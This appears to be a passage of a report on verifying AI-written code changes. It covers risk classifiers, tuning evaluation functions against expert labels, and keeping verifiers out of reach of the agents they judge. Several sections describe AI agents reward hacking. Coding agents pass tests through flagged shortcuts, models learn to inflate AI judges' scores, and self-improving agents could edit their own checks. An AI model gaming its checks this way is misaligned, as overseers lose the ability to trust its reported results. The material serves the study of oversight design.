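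The classifier makes mistakes. It labels 93% of data-integrity requests and 92% of security requests as high risk, so about one in thirteen could skip review unless another rule catches them. It also defaults to the low-risk label when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which is a poor default for faults caused by something absent from the code, like the missing key.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone approves 19.2% of the software company's pull requests. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These revert rates don't show whether AI approval is as safe as human approval, because they group changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. People may also keep the harder work for themselves, which could raise their revert rate.

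### What counts as low risk

Companies disagree about which changes are routine. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* lists configuration changes among those that don't need a second person once an AI has reviewed them. Meta (2025) describes configuration changes as a large source of incidents, second to code changes, and has built separate models to predict their risk. Even a one-line edit to the shop's payment settings could raise the number of retries from three to thirty.

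Reviewers also treat routine changes differently when AI wrote them. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 86.2% of respondents were willing to accept a human-written cleanup without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks, compared with 73.6% for an AI-written one.

The risk of an action also depends on when it is taken. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google assesses each action that an AI agent proposes on its live systems. Taking a group of servers out of service may be low risk on a quiet day but high risk when regional traffic peaks. The assessment therefore considers the time of day, current incidents and other releases in progress, which a score based only on the diff would miss.

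### Whether people use the time they gain

Sending fewer changes to people should leave them more time for the risky ones. At Vercel, reviewers went from 13 requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk requests got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk requests on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the share that reviewers approved with little or no scrutiny stayed at about 12%. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a request that the classifier had correctly labelled high risk and a person then approved.

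Meta tested a related idea in a randomised trial, described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues. Meta took 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% and assigned an additional expert reviewer to about half of them. Diff authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason. The diffs with an additional reviewer received 6.2% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. Reviewers spent only about 1% more time actively reading, and rejections did not rise significantly.

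The number of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold also rose by 9.6%. Lowering the score removed the warning, so authors had an incentive to do it, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean safer code. The trial did not count incidents, so it can't show whether the additional reviewers prevented any.

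## Setting and correcting the evaluation function

Risk scores reduce the number of changes that people read, but what a reviewer learns from one change still does little to help review the next. Under the third arrangement, people read only a sample of changes to find where the verifier goes wrong, then correct the criteria the verifier uses to judge every change. This saves more effort when each correction needs fewer labelled examples, and it works only if people can recognise what they want and write it down.

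### Weights, vetoes and the threshold

The online shop's evaluation function admits a change only if no veto applies and

0.5 × tests + 0.3 × AI review + 0.2 × smallness ≥ 0.85

where each score lies between 0 and 1. People can add or drop a criterion, or change how the verifier measures it. For example, they could give the full test score only to a change whose new tests fail on the old code.

The weights determine how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. If a change scores 0 on a criterion with weight w, its total can't exceed 1 − w. If the threshold is t, any criterion with a weight greater than 1 − t therefore acts as a hidden veto. Here 1 − t is 0.15, and all three weights are greater. That makes sense for the tests, but it means the shop also rejects every change with a smallness score of 0. Reducing the smallness weight to 0.15 and raising the weight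 of the tests to 0.55 would let a large change through if it were perfect in every other way.

Adjusting the threshold is less precise. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 would have stopped the retry loop that charges customers twice, which scored 0.92, but also every other change that scored between those values. Meta made this kind of adjustment when it relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%.

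A veto can target one fault, and people decide what triggers it and which exceptions apply. The shop's veto might reject any code that can send a second charge for the same order, unless every attempt carries the same idempotency key. If any retry triggered the veto, it would also block a harmless loop that retries exchange-rate lookups. In the user study in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), one participant wanted a similar distinction between criteria that an output may sometimes fail and those it "must absolutely pass".

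Anthropic's permission classifier relies on written rules, without numerical weights. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic combined fixed instructions with three slots that users could edit:

- *Trusted environment*: the code repositories, cloud storage and internal services that belong to the user's organisation. By default, this was only the repository the agent was working in.
- *Block rules*: more than twenty by default, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage, disabling logs and releasing software to live systems.
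- *Exceptions*: harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already lists.

The fixed instructions covered how to work out what a command really does and whether the user had consented to it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. A company that found such misses in its own sample could add rules, but it couldn't rewrite the instructions that had probably caused them.

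### From wrong verdicts to a new rule

Each round of correction starts with a sample of recent verdicts. The sample has to include admitted changes, because false admits can only be found among them. Experts label each change as good or bad, preferably without seeing the verdict, and write down why. A reason such as "charges twice if the reply gets lost" suggests what the verifier should have checked, while the label "bad" on an admitted change shows only that the verifier made a mistake.

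The team then groups the errors by cause. Suppose it finds nine false admits, five of which involve retries without a key. It writes one new rule for those five and leaves the rest of the function unchanged, so that it can tell what caused any difference in the results.

Next, the team tests the rule on labelled changes that nobody consulted while writing it. Otherwise, a bad rule could look perfect. For example, a rule that rejected every file with "retry" in its name might catch all five examples but miss the next faulty loop if it were in a file named "resend". If the rule passes, the shop releases the new evaluation function and starts again with a new sample.

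### Two hundred held-out changes

Suppose the shop has 200 such changes, 160 good and 40 bad. The old version of the function admits 150 of them, including 12 bad ones. With the rule on retry code, it admits 139, including 4 bad ones.

| | Old version | With the retry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes admitted | 138 | 135 |
| Good changes rejected | 22 | 25 |
| Bad changes admitted | 12 | 4 |
| Bad changes rejected | 28 | 36 |
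| False-admit rate | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| False-reject rate | 22 ÷ 160 = 13.8% | 25 ÷ 160 = 15.6% |

The rule stops eight more bad changes, but also three more good ones. But the test included only 40 bad changes, so the new version's true false-admit rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

The trade is also less favourable in ordinary traffic, where bad changes are rarer. If 2% of changes are bad, as in earlier examples, 10,000 changes include 200 bad ones and 9,800 good ones. At the same error rates, the rule would stop 40 more bad changes and about 184 more good ones. The rule would still be worthwhile if admitting a bad change does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which seems likely for a payment service.

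The team should also look at the three good changes the verifier now rejects. Perhaps the verifier didn't find the key because a shared function adds it. The team could write an exception for that case, but these 200 changes would then no longer be a fair test of the revised rule, because the team used some of them to write it. Each round of revision therefore uses up labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes designing groups of AI judges as a similar accounting problem, because fitting the judges and validating them draw on the same limited supply of labels.

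### What the loop costs

Reading 10,000 changes at 20 minutes each takes about 3,333 hours. For the loop, suppose two experts each label 400 changes, half to find errors and half to test the correction. That takes 267 hours, and grouping the errors, then writing and testing the rule, might take another 40. The new version would also reject about 1,711 of the 10,000 changes. If a person reviews each of those, the total is about 877 hours, roughly a quarter of the time it takes to read everything.

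This estimate assumes that the shop can easily find 40 bad changes for its test. If 2% of changes are bad, the shop would need a random sample of about 2,000 to get that many. Labelling each one twice would take 1,333 hours instead of 133, and the total would rise to about 2,077 hours, or 62% of the time needed to read everything. The shop could save time by testing on changes that engineers later reverted, or by planting faults, but the error rates it measured might not apply to ordinary changes. Later rounds should take less time, because the shop can reuse old labels to check that a new rule hasn't undone an earlier correction.

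Reading every change in five minutes would take only 833 hours, but would probably reveal few errors. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had two teams of engineers judge AI-written patches at about this pace, using only the title, summary and patch. Of 36 patches that had failed hidden tests, one team failed to identify 33 as incorrect and the other 32. The researchers had chosen 25 of the 36 because an AI model that knew they had failed couldn't explain why from the patch, but both teams also missed 10 of the remaining 11. Experts who labelled changes this quickly, with so little information, would build the same mistakes into the evaluation function.

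### Expert corrections at a supercomputing centre

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a real loop at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre. An AI assistant there answers users' questions, and a verifier looks for the cause of bad answers, which might be missing documentation, a failed search, poor instructions, the model or a broken tool. This verifier produces diagnoses and does not admit or reject changes, but people correct it in much the same way as one that does.

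Three scientists labelled 150 answers, and a fourth settled disagreements. When they corrected a diagnosis, they wrote down their reasons. The team used 98 of the answers to develop corrections and kept the other 52 for testing, with no conversation split between the two groups. Before running each proposed change to the verifier, the team named the diagnoses that the change should correct and others that should stay the same.

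The team accepted three of 12 proposed changes. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 kept for testing. One accepted change let an AI judge overrule the verifier's fixed rules, but only where a rule had relied on evidence the judge could check itself. Most of the rejected changes were meant to alter a conclusion without giving the judge better evidence.

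To measure random variation, Jiang and colleagues also tried an edit that left the meaning of the instructions unchanged. It altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, with only two altered in both. If a team tries a new criterion once and a few verdicts improve, the improvement may therefore be due to chance. Even the gain of five on the test answers is modest. If each altered diagnosis were equally likely to get better or worse, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. About two-thirds of the 150 labels also came from a single expert, and the rarest causes had too few examples for reliable estimates.

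Another of their experiments shows why a team should measure both kinds of error. The researchers changed the assistant's instructions to reduce unnecessary clarifying questions. With one model, the number of answers containing any clarifying question, necessary or not, fell from 128 to 101 out of 288. But the number lacking a necessary question rose from 4 to 9, which a team that counted only the questions asked would have missed.

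### Four edits kept out of 32

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop in *Veritas* to improve a system that writes verifiers. Given a task and its starting conditions, the system writes a program to judge later attempts. In each of 32 rounds, either an AI model or the researchers proposed one edit to the system. A mechanical check rejected edits that might fit only particular cases, such as those that named a task. The team kept an edit if the resulting verifiers agreed better with the official verdicts on a separate set of validation tasks.

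Only four edits survived. Two were instructions to the system, one to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong attempts, and one to check its own output. The other two changed how the system delivered verifiers for two benchmarks outside the paper's main results.

The standard for keeping an edit rose during the project. The team accepted both general principles in the first four rounds, when a positive average was enough as long as no benchmark got worse and the regression checks passed. In the last seven rounds, an edit also had to pass a statistical test and a repeat run, and the team kept none. We can't tell whether the two principles would have met that standard. All 32 edits were expected to help, and most didn't, which is a good reason to test a revised criterion before relying on it.

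Zhang and colleagues could run so many rounds because the benchmarks supplied the reference verdicts. Agreement with those verdicts shows that the verifiers reproduce the benchmarks' standards, which may differ from what an expert or a customer would want.

### Criteria that shift during grading

Experts may not know exactly what they want until they start labelling. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then selects automated checks that match the user's grades. In the main task, a language model had to pick out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets.

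Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of errors and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another, who had to decide whether a company named only in a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

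People therefore need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would solve this, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones left open. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how quickly an experienced payments team's criteria would stop changing.

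A person who changes a criterion, for example from "all" to "most", may have understood the task better or may have lowered their standards to match what the system produces. The shop should therefore record the reason for each revision, so that someone who did not grade the examples can question it.

Shifting criteria also make old labels unreliable. If experts had labelled some retry loops as good before anyone thought about lost replies, a test would count the new rule's correct rejections as false rejects. This could explain some of the three additional false rejects in the shop's test. When the shop revises a criterion, it should relabel the affected cases without trying to match earlier grades. One participant in the study twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

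Having people help choose the criteria may still improve the checks. The researchers compared EvalGen with a fully automated system on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers chose themselves, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automated system's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets of checks wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. In a similar test on transcripts of doctor-patient calls, human involvement reduced the number of checks from five to three but did not improve detection.

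### Getting by with fewer expert labels

Later work suggests that a few labels can be a useful start. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, recommends beginning with about five examples in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*. If the evaluation then ranks two versions of a system differently from a skilled human judge, he treats this as an error in the evaluation and corrects it. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that 16 human labels per topic improved automated judgements of search results, with more than half of the gain coming from the first four. Those four included one example of each grade, which probably showed how people distinguished the grades. A shop that labelled four random changes may not gain as much, because probably none of the four would be bad.

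*TAG* (2026) recommends adjusting an AI judge to match the expert's pattern of acceptances and rejections, because maximising accuracy alone can favour a judge that accepts nearly everything.

Doing without human labels altogether looks less promising. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges score texts, then used one of those models to rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the researchers did not confirm an improvement in either kind of agreement. Disagreement among judges can show which criteria are unclear, but someone still has to decide what those criteria should mean.

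Companies can also label a change by what later happened to it. Shahidi and colleagues had an AI model revise a judge's instructions until its verdicts better matched these outcomes. On 85 held-out tasks with hidden tests, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.60. That judge could compare each patch with one engineers had already put into use, which is rarely possible for a new change. Without this comparison, agreement after revision was only 0.35 on another set of 85 tasks, and the judge caught 5 of 13 failures.

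Records of which changes engineers merged or abandoned are noisier. Engineers may abandon a sound change because someone else has already done the work, or merge a bad one because they miss the fault. The researchers therefore had another model, which they call a teacher, set aside labels it couldn't explain from the change itself. When they tested it by reversing a quarter of the labels in one set, the teacher failed to set aside 19 of the 22 abandoned changes they had relabelled as merged. It would probably also keep the shop's retry loop as an example of good code, because an engineer merged it and nothing in the diff looks wrong.

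A correction that works for one workflow may not work for another. After Meta changed the workflow of an agent that speeds up code, Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated the judge that evaluates the agent's changes. On 17 changes from the new workflow, the judge's agreement with merge decisions rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from older workflows, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The samples are small, but a company that uses several agents should check a revised evaluation function on changes from all of them.

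### Agreeing on criteria before work starts

People can also set the evaluation function for a single task in advance. Before the shop's agent touches the payment code, the team could approve a plan or a list of acceptance criteria. A plan says how the agent will do the work, for example by adding three retries inside the function that contacts the processor. Acceptance criteria describe the result and leave the method open:

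- Every payable order produces exactly one charge, even if the processor debits the card and its reply gets lost.
- The customer never waits more than 15 seconds.
- The change doesn't alter how refunds work.

When the team approves the test criteria before the agent writes code, the agent can try several designs, and a verifier can test each one without asking a person again. The agent also can't choose tests afterwards to suit its code. Approving only a plan gives less protection, since the agent could follow every step of a payment retry plan and still charge customers twice.

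AI systems can help draft the criteria. Zhang and colleagues in effect tested this, because their system has to write each verifier before any attempt at the task exists. With one model, the verifiers' verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement with the official ones of 0.79 on customer-service tasks, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The verifiers were usually too strict, and on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A person who approves draft criteria should therefore look for unnecessary requirements as well as missing ones.

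Criteria drift limits what advance approval can achieve, because people will leave out requirements that they would recognise only in a finished change. Advance approval therefore suits recurring tasks, such as removing unused code, where earlier results have already revealed most of the missing requirements. For a new kind of task, the team should expect to revise the criteria after seeing the first few attempts, or have a person review those attempts in full.

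### Advance approval of medical device changes

US medical device regulation includes a formal version of this arrangement. A manufacturer normally must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each.

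In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to include three parts in such plans for AI software. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, and what performance a new version must reach. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

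For software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, a plan might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on images from newer scanners, provided that it detects no fewer bleeds and raises no more false alarms than the current version on a separate test set. Teaching the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan, because that would change the device's intended use.

The manufacturer generally can't loosen an authorised plan without returning to the FDA. A company that governs its own evaluation function has no such outside check unless it creates one. At the shop, the same manager could be responsible for both releasing changes quickly and setting the threshold they must meet. The FDA's plans also cover a limited number of changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance. These plans are a useful precedent for approving kinds of change and their tests together,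 but they don't show that the approach works for thousands of varied changes a day.

### Where it becomes hard to scale

Each improvement to the evaluation function makes the remaining errors take longer to find. If 2% of the shop's changes are bad, about one in 142 changes admitted by the old version is bad. With the retry rule, about one in 414 is. At 20 minutes per change, an expert would then have to read for about 138 hours to find one bad change, even if they recognised every fault they saw.

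Random samples are even less likely to contain a very rare harm. If a fault affects one change in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label the attempt. Teams can add cases from incident reports, plant faults or write vetoes against outcomes they fear. The shop can forbid double charges before one turns up in a sample, but someone has to think of the possibility.

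Disagreement among experts limits how finely a team can tune the function. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had previously merged. If the shop's experts mistakenly label 3% of good changes as bad, about five of the 40 "bad" changes in its test set are good. That is more than the four "bad" changes the new version accepts, so further tuning might only reproduce the experts' mistakes. Having two people label each change helps find such errors. When they disagree, their written reasons may also reveal a criterion the team hasn't agreed on.

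A wrong criterion can do more damage than a wrong approval because the verifier applies it to every later change. Suppose the exception in the shop's veto accepts any charge request that includes a key. A retry loop could then pass by generating a new key for each attempt, even though the processor would treat each attempt as a separate charge. If 1% of the next 10,000 changes contained such a loop, the exception would clear all 100. Different human reviewers would also make mistakes, but not all the same one, so somebody would probably object. Agents that adapt to the verifier could also produce such loops more often.

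The shop can reduce this risk by running a new version alongside the old one for a while, with only the old one making decisions, and reading the changes on which they disagree. This would not reveal errors that both versions share. But once someone finds the flaw in the exception, the shop can run the corrected function on every stored change and list the ones it should not have admitted. With human sign-off alone, reviewers would have to reread the stored changes to find them.

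## Keeping the verifier out of reach of what it judges

A verifier's measured error rates apply to the agents whose changes it judged during the measurement. The rates can rise later even if the verifier stays the same, because developers train and select agents partly on verdicts like its own. They can also rise if an agent can edit the verifier. Removing the agent's access prevents such edits, but not the effects of training and selection.

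### Getting better at passing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 600 solve the task and pass, 30 pass without solving it, and 370 fail. Training rewards all 630 passes equally, so about 5% of the attempts it rewards didn't solve the task. If the model can repeat whatever produced those 30 passes more easily than it can improve at the task, the share of false passes will grow while the pass rate rises.

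This doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it affects both of the usual verifiers. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model trained on a test suite can pass it and still be wrong on inputs the suite omits. A model trained on a learned estimate of quality drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct. A company that never trains a model creates a milder version of the same pressure when it tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

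### Four verifiers for training coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, examines four kinds of verifier. The team wants a verifier to be scalable enough for training, to capture what the user wants, and to be robust, meaning that it stays accurate as the model learns from it. It finds that most verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of what people want. AI judges are scalable and capture more, but a stronger model can exploit them. Human experts are robust and good at judging what people want, but they can't review enough work.

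| Verifier | Task | Result of using it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests plus a monitor of the agent's behaviour | Fixing bugs | 60.5% solved without a flagged shortcut, against 40.2% with tests alone |
| AI judge that operates the finished page in a browser | Building web pages | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies, interpreted by an AI judge | Everyday software work | 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations |
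| AI agent that inspects and tests a whole program | Writing a program from a description | Score of 23.5, against 21.6 with the same number of randomly chosen examples |

The first experiment shows most clearly how a test score can mislead. The monitor checked the record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The first row below is the sum of the other two.

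| Average over the three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model trained without the monitor looks almost eight percentage points better on test results alone. Late in its training, its rate of unflagged solutions fell sharply while its pass rate could stay high, so someone watching only the tests would have seen no reason to stop training.

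These figures depend on the same monitor that was used in training. Any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate solution, and some flagged attempts may have contained sound fixes. Still, closing several known loopholes in the test environment had not been enough to prevent shortcuts. In an earlier analysis, one kind of shortcut appeared in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

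In the web-page results, an AI judge that scored code and screenshots against a checklist ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge could help a company choose a model and still be a poor gate for individual changes. When the team used judges of this kind as training rewards, models learned to raise their scores without making better pages. The judge that operated the page was less vulnerable to this.

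Users know best what they wanted, but they can react only to what they notice. In the team's data, 76.6% of the replies after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A developer who saw the online shop's payments succeed would probably move on to the next task without noticing the double charges.

The fourth verifier helped modestly. Training on about twice as many examples, without using the verifier to choose among them, eventually produced a score of 24.8.

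### Who updates the verifier

The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so verification has to develop along with the model it judges. It argues that a verifier only approximates what people want. People often can't state a requirement until they see it violated, and a more capable model finds more of the differences between the approximation and the real goal.

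The experiments support a narrower claim, that adding a monitor to a set of tests helped. The main comparison was between a monitor updated during training and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed. For the agent that judges whole programs, updating it alongside the model is a proposal for future work. A sound proof checker is a partial exception to the general claim, because a more capable model still can't get a false proof past it, though it may find more gaps in the specification.

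*The Verification Horizon* leaves open who should update the monitor. During training, an AI reviewer inspected samples of recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the recurring ones were added to the monitor. The paper doesn't specify who decided that a pattern was illegitimate, whether a person approved it before it affected training, or who would notice if the monitor began to penalise good work. If an AI reviewer does all of this, the monitor inherits the reviewer's blind spots.

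*Verify by Doing* (2026) lets an AI model edit an agent and its evaluator together, including the evaluator's instructions and criteria, but the model can neither see nor edit the official task scores. Researchers can therefore use those scores to check whether the agent and evaluator have improved or have only come to agree with each other.

### Proposals that can't mention the evaluator

Many companies would want their agents to propose improvements to their own rules without being able to change how the company judges those proposals. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a design for this in Antahkarana, an open system for running AI agents. The system gives each proposed action a risk score, and its policy sets the scores at which it sends a notification or blocks the action.

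An agent can propose changes to that policy only in a restricted format. The format has terms for policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, but none for the procedure that evaluates proposals, so an agent can't propose a change to that procedure. This is safer than telling the agent to leave the evaluator alone, because it doesn't depend on the agent's obedience.

A fixed procedure then handles each proposal:

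1. It tests the proposed policy on a collection of attacks and on recorded cases.
2. It closes the proposal if the measured effect differs from the predicted one.
3. It works out whether the proposal makes the policy stricter or looser, without relying on the agent's description.
4. It can apply a stricter policy automatically, but a looser one always needs a person to merge it.

In a demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 after some near misses. Nobody had to approve this because a lower threshold flags more actions.

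Soni checked the design's rules by listing every state of small models of the system, the main ones having between 72 and 291 states. For each rule, he also built deliberately broken versions to confirm that the checker could detect a violation. But the models leave out the learned component that produces the risk scores, and all the results come from the project's own tests. Soni acknowledges both limits, and that checking the design does not verify the full program.

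The restricted format protects the evaluator only if the agent can't reach it another way. An agent that can edit any file in a repository may be able to edit its tests. Proofs have the same weakness. *L3M* (2026) explains that the build fails if a change breaks a proven guarantee, but succeeds if the change rewrites the guarantee itself. In the design in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the component that writes changes can't read the evaluation code, run tests or apply its own changes.

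A verifier can be inaccurate even when it is completely separate from what it judges. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that works in isolation from the programs that score it. Two of the verifiers its operator wrote were still exploitable for a full round of improvement before anyone fixed them.

### When tightening does harm

A stricter policy can't allow an action that the old one would have stopped, but it can do harm by blocking needed changes, and the strictest possible policy blocks everything. If the shop's agent blocked all changes to the payment service after a near miss, it would also block the fix for the double charges.

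Small restrictions can add up to the same result. If each new rule wrongly rejects 2% of the good changes that still get through, then after 30 rules the gate rejects about 45% of good changes. Soni's procedure guards against this by comparing false alarms on recorded cases, but a small collection will miss some bad rules. A rule that wrongly rejects 2% of good changes has about a 36% chance of rejecting none of 50 recorded good cases. Because removing a rule loosens the policy, every mistaken restriction stays until a person acts.

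Stricter rules can also give people more to read. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of flagged actions from 20% to 41%. People may catch less when they have twice as much to check, as happens in code review.

It may not be clear which version of an AI reviewer's instructions is stricter. The Qwen team rewrote the instructions for its program-judging agent several times and measured how often the agent picked the best of up to four programs. With the fourth version, the agent succeeded on 67.4% of tasks. The fifth added more prohibitions and procedural rules, and success fell to 59.6%. The set had only 104 tasks, so chance may explain part of the drop, but a longer list of rules evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement. Software can reliably tell tightening from loosening only for simple settings,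 such as a numerical threshold.

### Why no automatic gate is always right

It would be convenient if a good enough gate could avoid false admits and false rejects altogether. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can do this for every possible change to a program. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The gate is a fixed computable procedure that always finishes with a verdict.
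- A proposed program may run for any length of time, and may run the gate on itself.
- The score depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs score higher than others.
- The gate has to be right about every pair of current and proposed programs.

In the proof, the current program outputs 0, and a replacement counts as better if it outputs 1. One replacement, q, runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate admits it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem in computing guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Since the gate always finishes, q does too.

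| The gate's verdict on q | What q does | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Outputs 0, so it is no improvement | False admit |
| Reject | Outputs 1, so it is an improvement | False reject |

Either verdict is wrong, so no gate of this kind can avoid both false admits and false rejections. It can easily avoid false admits alone by rejecting everything.

Moser and colleagues also show that some apparent ways around the theorem fail. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list still fails if q is the only candidate that could be an improvement. Random choices don't help either. If a gate errs at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could try all its possible coin flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and an agent can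 learn about a hidden gate from its verdicts.

The researchers acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that the first theorem is close to one Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is also a worst-case result. A gate could be right about every change anyone ever submits to the shop and still be wrong about q, so the theorem doesn't show how often real gates fail. It doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because the proof covers only computable procedures, but this isn't evidence that people judge changes better.

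*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers gates that classify a long series of changes when some safe and unsafe ones look alike. Suppose such a gate becomes stricter fast enough to keep its total risk of admitting unsafe changes finite. For the risk schedules in the paper's main theorem, the share of good changes it admits then shrinks so quickly that its total usefulness is finite too. A gate that proves changes safe within a limited range can avoid this trade-off.

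### What a time limit restores

The first theorem no longer applies if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then run each proposal on a finite list up to the limit and admit the first that scores higher than the current program. They also limit the time for generating each proposal, so the whole procedure always finishes. Measured by this time-limited score, the procedure admits only improvements and never misses one on the list.

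The troublesome program q fails here because it has to run the gate before it can answer. The gate runs candidates for up to the full time limit, so running the gate takes longer than the limit. q runs out of time and scores zero, so the gate's rejection is correct.

However, the guarantee covers only the limited score, which can rise while the true one falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each new version does one more task quickly and gives up on another. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

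| Round | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Not solved | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate applies its standard correctly to every version it admits, yet the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to mislead the gate. The shop could lose money in a similar way if it watched each release for an hour, saw more completed payments, and never counted the refunds that followed weeks later. The researchers recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the decline in tasks solved.

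### A machine that changes only what it can prove

A gate can also accept rejecting some good changes to avoid admitting any bad ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula for its expected success. One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs.

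The proof must show that making the change now has higher expected utility than keeping the current program and continuing to search. Further search might find a better change, so the comparison takes later changes into account. Schmidhuber therefore calls each accepted change globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

The drawback is that the machine has to forgo every improvement it can't prove. Some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. Moser and colleagues show that for the score in their theorem, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. In the shop's case, an agent whose axioms didn't cover how the card processor treats idempotency keys would have to reject even a correct retry loop.

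Unlike Soni's design, the Gödel machine has no protected evaluator. It can rewrite its proof searcher, and even its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old. The protection comes from the proof, so it is only as good as the initial axioms. If they left out double charges, the machine could prove that a harmful change was an improvement, and nothing would prompt it to correct the omission.

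*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) drops the proof requirement as impractical. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and test results instead provide the evidence that a new version is better. This makes self-improvement feasible, but brings back the risk that a new version is only better at the tests. The agents can't edit the surrounding process that picks which versions to develop further.

### Which changes to the verifier need sign-off

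A company that lets ordinary changes take effect without a person's approval should still require it for most changes to the verifier.

| Change to the verifier | Human sign-off? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold, removing a veto or adding an exception | Yes | The new version may admit changes that the old one stopped |
| Changing the weights, or an AI reviewer's model or instructions | Yes | The verifier may become stricter on some changes and looser on others |
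| Changing the specification, or the labelled cases that measure the verifier | Yes | A lower standard would look like better performance |
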